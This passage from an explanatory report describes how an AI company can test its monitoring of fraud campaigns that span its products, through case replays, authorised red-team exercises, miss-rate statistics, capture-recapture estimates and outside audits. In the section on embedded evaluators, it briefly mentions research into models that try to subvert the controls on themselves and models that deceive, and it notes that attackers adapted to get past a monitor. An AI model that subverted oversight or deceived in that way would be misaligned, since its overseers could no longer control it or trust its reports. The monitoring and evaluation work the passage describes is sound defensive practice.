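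The easiest test uses cases the company has already closed. An investigator collects every surviving record of a campaign from all the products and puts them in chronological order. An analyst who doesn't know how the case ended then reads them one at a time and notes what action, if any, the evidence so far would justify. The investigator marks the earliest point where evidence from a single product justified action, and the earliest point where the combined evidence did.

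A replay of the invented course might look like this.

| When | New record | One product's evidence | Joined evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The ad and the course page pass review | Weak | Weak |
| Day 2 | Daniel asks visitors about their savings | Weak | The course page connects the advertiser to the developer, but many schools use sales bots |
| Day 9, 9:00 | The agent builds a payment page for a student fund, with the adviser's phone number at the bottom | Weak | Daniel's instructions contain the same number, so lessons have turned into a fund: enough to hold payments |
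| Day 9, 11:00 | The adviser translates the message about Friday | Weak | Stronger |
| Day 9, 15:00 | The first student pays | Weak | Stronger |
| Day 12 | The 25th student pays, and several complain about the page | Enough to act | Enough to act |

Joining the evidence would have protected all 25 students here, but the result depends on the phone number. Without it, the course page would connect two of the accounts and the payment page's address would connect the other two, but nothing would connect the two pairs. The company should run the replay again without the best link, since an operator could easily leave a phone number off a page.

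A replay of Operation "Date Bait" might give a different result, because the staff's daily reports were all in ChatGPT. For each case, the company should record whether the evidence was scattered across products, unread, not covered by the rules, or not acted on.

Several things can make a replay look better than it should:

- **Hindsight.** An analyst who knows that every file is a fraud will find fraud early. The investigator should mix in honest customers, including a school that really does run a licensed fund.
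- **Later information.** A list of bad domains may include the payment page today but not have included it on Day 9. The replay has to use the list as it was.
- **Deleted logs.** If the company deletes chats after 30 days, slow campaigns drop out of the test and the monitor looks faster than it is. The company should count these cases separately.
- **Reused cases.** A monitor will do well on the cases that its designers used to tune it, so the company needs to keep some back.

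The company should also run the rule over everyone else's records from the same days, because a rule that catches the course on Day 9 isn't much use if it also flags 5,000 schools that morning.

Even a careful replay covers only campaigns that somebody caught. For operators who behave differently, the company has to invent some.

### Exercises that cross products

In an authorised exercise, testers play the operator. They open accounts under different names, submit an ad, run a persona on the API, translate the adviser's messages and have the agent build a payment page. Other testers play the students, so nobody outside the exercise sees the ad or loses money. The analysts on duty shouldn't know about the exercise, but a few senior people must, so that someone can stop it and prevent a false report to the police. If the funnel runs through another company's messaging app, that company must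 also agree.

The comparison group should be harmless customers who use the same features, such as marketing firms, online schools and shops with sales bots. Ordinary chat users would make the test too easy, because almost any monitor can tell them apart from someone who buys ads and builds payment pages. The customers' accounts should also resemble the testers' accounts in age and payment history, or the monitor may just learn to recognise new accounts. A stray piece of text in the honest requests caused a similar problem for Sun and colleagues.

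Scoring every exercise twice, with and without the joined evidence, helps show what joining adds. Suppose that in 30 exercises the separate reviews catch 15 campaigns and reviews of the joined evidence catch 24. Among 300 honest customers, the separate reviews flag six and the joined reviews flag nine. Joining the evidence then catches nine more campaigns but also flags three more honest customers.

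The exercise doesn't measure precision in real traffic, where operators are far rarer, so this may not be as good a tradeoff as it looks. If one such customer in 10,000 is an operator, the joined evidence will produce about 375 false flags for every correct one.

#### What a perfect score means

Now suppose the monitor catches all 30 campaigns. It may still miss some real ones. If its true miss rate is *m*, and the exercises are independent, the chance of no misses in 30 is (1 − *m*)³⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

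*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%

If a monitor catches the campaign in all 30 exercises, the company can say with 95% confidence only that its miss rate is below about 9.5%. A monitor that misses 9.5% of campaigns would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of exercises gives a quick approximation of this limit, here 10%.

Ruling out a miss rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes 59 exercises without a miss, and ruling out 1% or more takes 299. A single miss in 30 exercises raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 15%.

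These limits assume that the exercises resemble real campaigns and differ from each other. Thirty versions of one script, with the same ad and payment trick, are closer to one exercise than to 30. Testers should also be free to change methods that fail, as the people who attacked Brown and colleagues' monitor did.

### Estimating what was missed

A company can estimate the total number of misuse campaigns, including those it missed, if it has two separate ways of finding them. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check what share of a second catch has marks.

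Suppose that in one year internal monitoring finds 60 campaigns and outside tips, from banks, users and other companies, reveal 40. Twenty-four campaigns are in both groups. Monitoring therefore found 24 of the 40 that outsiders knew about, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all campaigns, its 60 finds imply a total of 100:

60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The two channels together found 76 different campaigns (60 + 40 − 24) out of an estimated 100, so both missed about 24. Even if every assumption held, chance would make the total uncertain, and a reasonable range would be roughly 80 to 120.

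The weakest assumption is that a campaign found by monitoring is no more likely than any other to be revealed by a tip. A clumsy operator who reuses a domain and robs hundreds of people will probably trigger the monitoring and also prompt tips from victims. Suppose there are 250 campaigns, 50 clumsy and 200 careful. Monitoring finds 80% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the careful ones, while tips reveal 60% and 5%.

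| | Real total | Found by monitoring | Found through tips | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy | 50 | 40 | 30 | 24 |
| Careful | 200 | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| All | 250 | 60 | 40 | 25 |

The company would see almost the same figures as before and estimate a total of 96 campaigns. The true total is more than twice that, including 175 campaigns that neither channel found. Estimating each type of campaign separately helps if the company can tell the types apart, but it would have very little data for the careful type, since only one careful campaign turned up in both channels.

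Other errors can raise or lower the estimate. If the company tells a bank about a campaign and the bank later reports the same campaign back as a tip, the overlap grows and the estimate falls. The overlap shrinks if the company fails to notice that a tip and an internal case concern the same operator, so recognising only 20 of the 24 matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 120.

A random sample partly avoids the problem of easy cases. Suppose 50,000 unflagged customers used the highest-ranked path on the product map last year. Analysts pick 500 at random, examine each thoroughly and find two operators. That suggests about 200 operators among the unflagged customers, but with only two cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 700. Analysts can still miss an operator who leaves no trace, and the examinations intrude on nearly 500 innocent customers.

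### Outside checks

A company that tests itself can choose which cases to replay and which results to publish. Outsiders can reduce this problem, but most existing outside checks have other purposes.

#### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and publish the report. The audit covers the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an auditor could ask about a fraud that starts in an ad and continues in a chat. The Act doesn't specifically require a test that spans several products.

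An audit of OpenAI might also leave out Daniel, who runs on the API, because the designation is for ChatGPT. Earlier platforms had about a year after their duties began to complete a first audit, so OpenAI's may not be ready until early 2028.

Audits don't guarantee good monitoring either. Facebook and Instagram have had to undergo them since 2024, but the European Commission still provisionally concluded that Meta had not properly assessed the risk from scam ads.

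#### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. None of the published scopes for this work mentions customer misuse that spans several products.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and named the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that METR's six researchers have company laptops and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. It is unclear whether those tools show customers' accounts. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can remove certain kinds of information from them,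 including customer data.

METR's first assessment under this kind of access examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Accenture's remit comes closest to covering misuse. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) includes "testing model safeguards" in the work, which could cover attempts to get harmful help from Claude. Testing one model's safeguards would still leave most of a harm funnel untested.

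OpenAI's assessments are narrower in scope. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as OpenAI's four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Two days after the announcement, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* put protection against misuse under a different heading, the deployment of models outside the company. By OpenAI's own categories, scams run by its customers are therefore outside the first phase.

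The individual projects fit that reading:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors.
- Goodfire is analysing the inside of models during training.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and has provisionally agreed to test a monitor again. A stress test of that sort could be adapted to operators who use several products.
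- Transluce is spending six weeks on OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception by models.

Calling this a failure would be unfair, because these evaluators are working on a different and possibly more serious problem. But a company's "independent evaluators" may not have checked its ads, its API customers or the connections between them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out some terms that would suit an audit of cross-product monitoring. Transluce's staff take no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for further access OpenAI declined. Transluce's complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, even if OpenAI removes parts of the public version.

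Limits on auditors' access to employees and internal chat would also cause trouble. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal chat. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't already approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. For cross-product misuse, the most useful witness might be an ads analyst who raised a case that the API team then ignored, and an auditor who needs permission to talk to employees may never hear of that person.

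Redaction is a harder problem. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. A company has good reasons to keep its fraud signals and customers' records out of a public report. It has much less reason to withhold totals, such as the number of exercises and misses, because an operator could learn very little from them about how to avoid detection.

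### What an auditor should ask

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its models, and gives the example of whether its monitors cover all deployments. An auditor of misuse monitoring could start by checking that coverage, but also needs a specific claim to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that AI companies don't yet make structured safety claims that outsiders could prove wrong. Cotra is writing about losing control of AI, and nobody has settled how to measure that risk. Fraud is easier to measure because victims and payments can at least be counted. For instance, a company could claim that it stops 80% of test fraud campaigns on the main paths through its products before the first payment, while interrupting fewer than one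 in 1,000 honest customers.

| Question | A satisfactory answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which paths between products do you monitor? | A dated map, an owner for each path, and the paths left out with the reasons |
| How early could you have stopped your last 20 campaigns? | Replays showing when one product's evidence was enough and when joined evidence was, with the victims and losses at each point; cases with deleted logs listed separately |
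| What happened in your exercises? | The number of runs and misses, the highest miss rate they allow, results with and without joining, and results for honest customers using the same features |
| How many campaigns do you think you missed? | Counts from two channels and their overlap, a random sample of unflagged customers, and an explanation of why the estimate may be too low |
| Whom did you harm by mistake? | People affected and days lost, the time taken by appeals, and the number of innocent people whose private records employees opened |
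| Which likely campaigns did you leave running? | Each case above the threshold for action, who decided to wait, the reason, and the revenue involved |
| What have you not let me see? | A list of refused records, interviews and tests that the auditor may publish |
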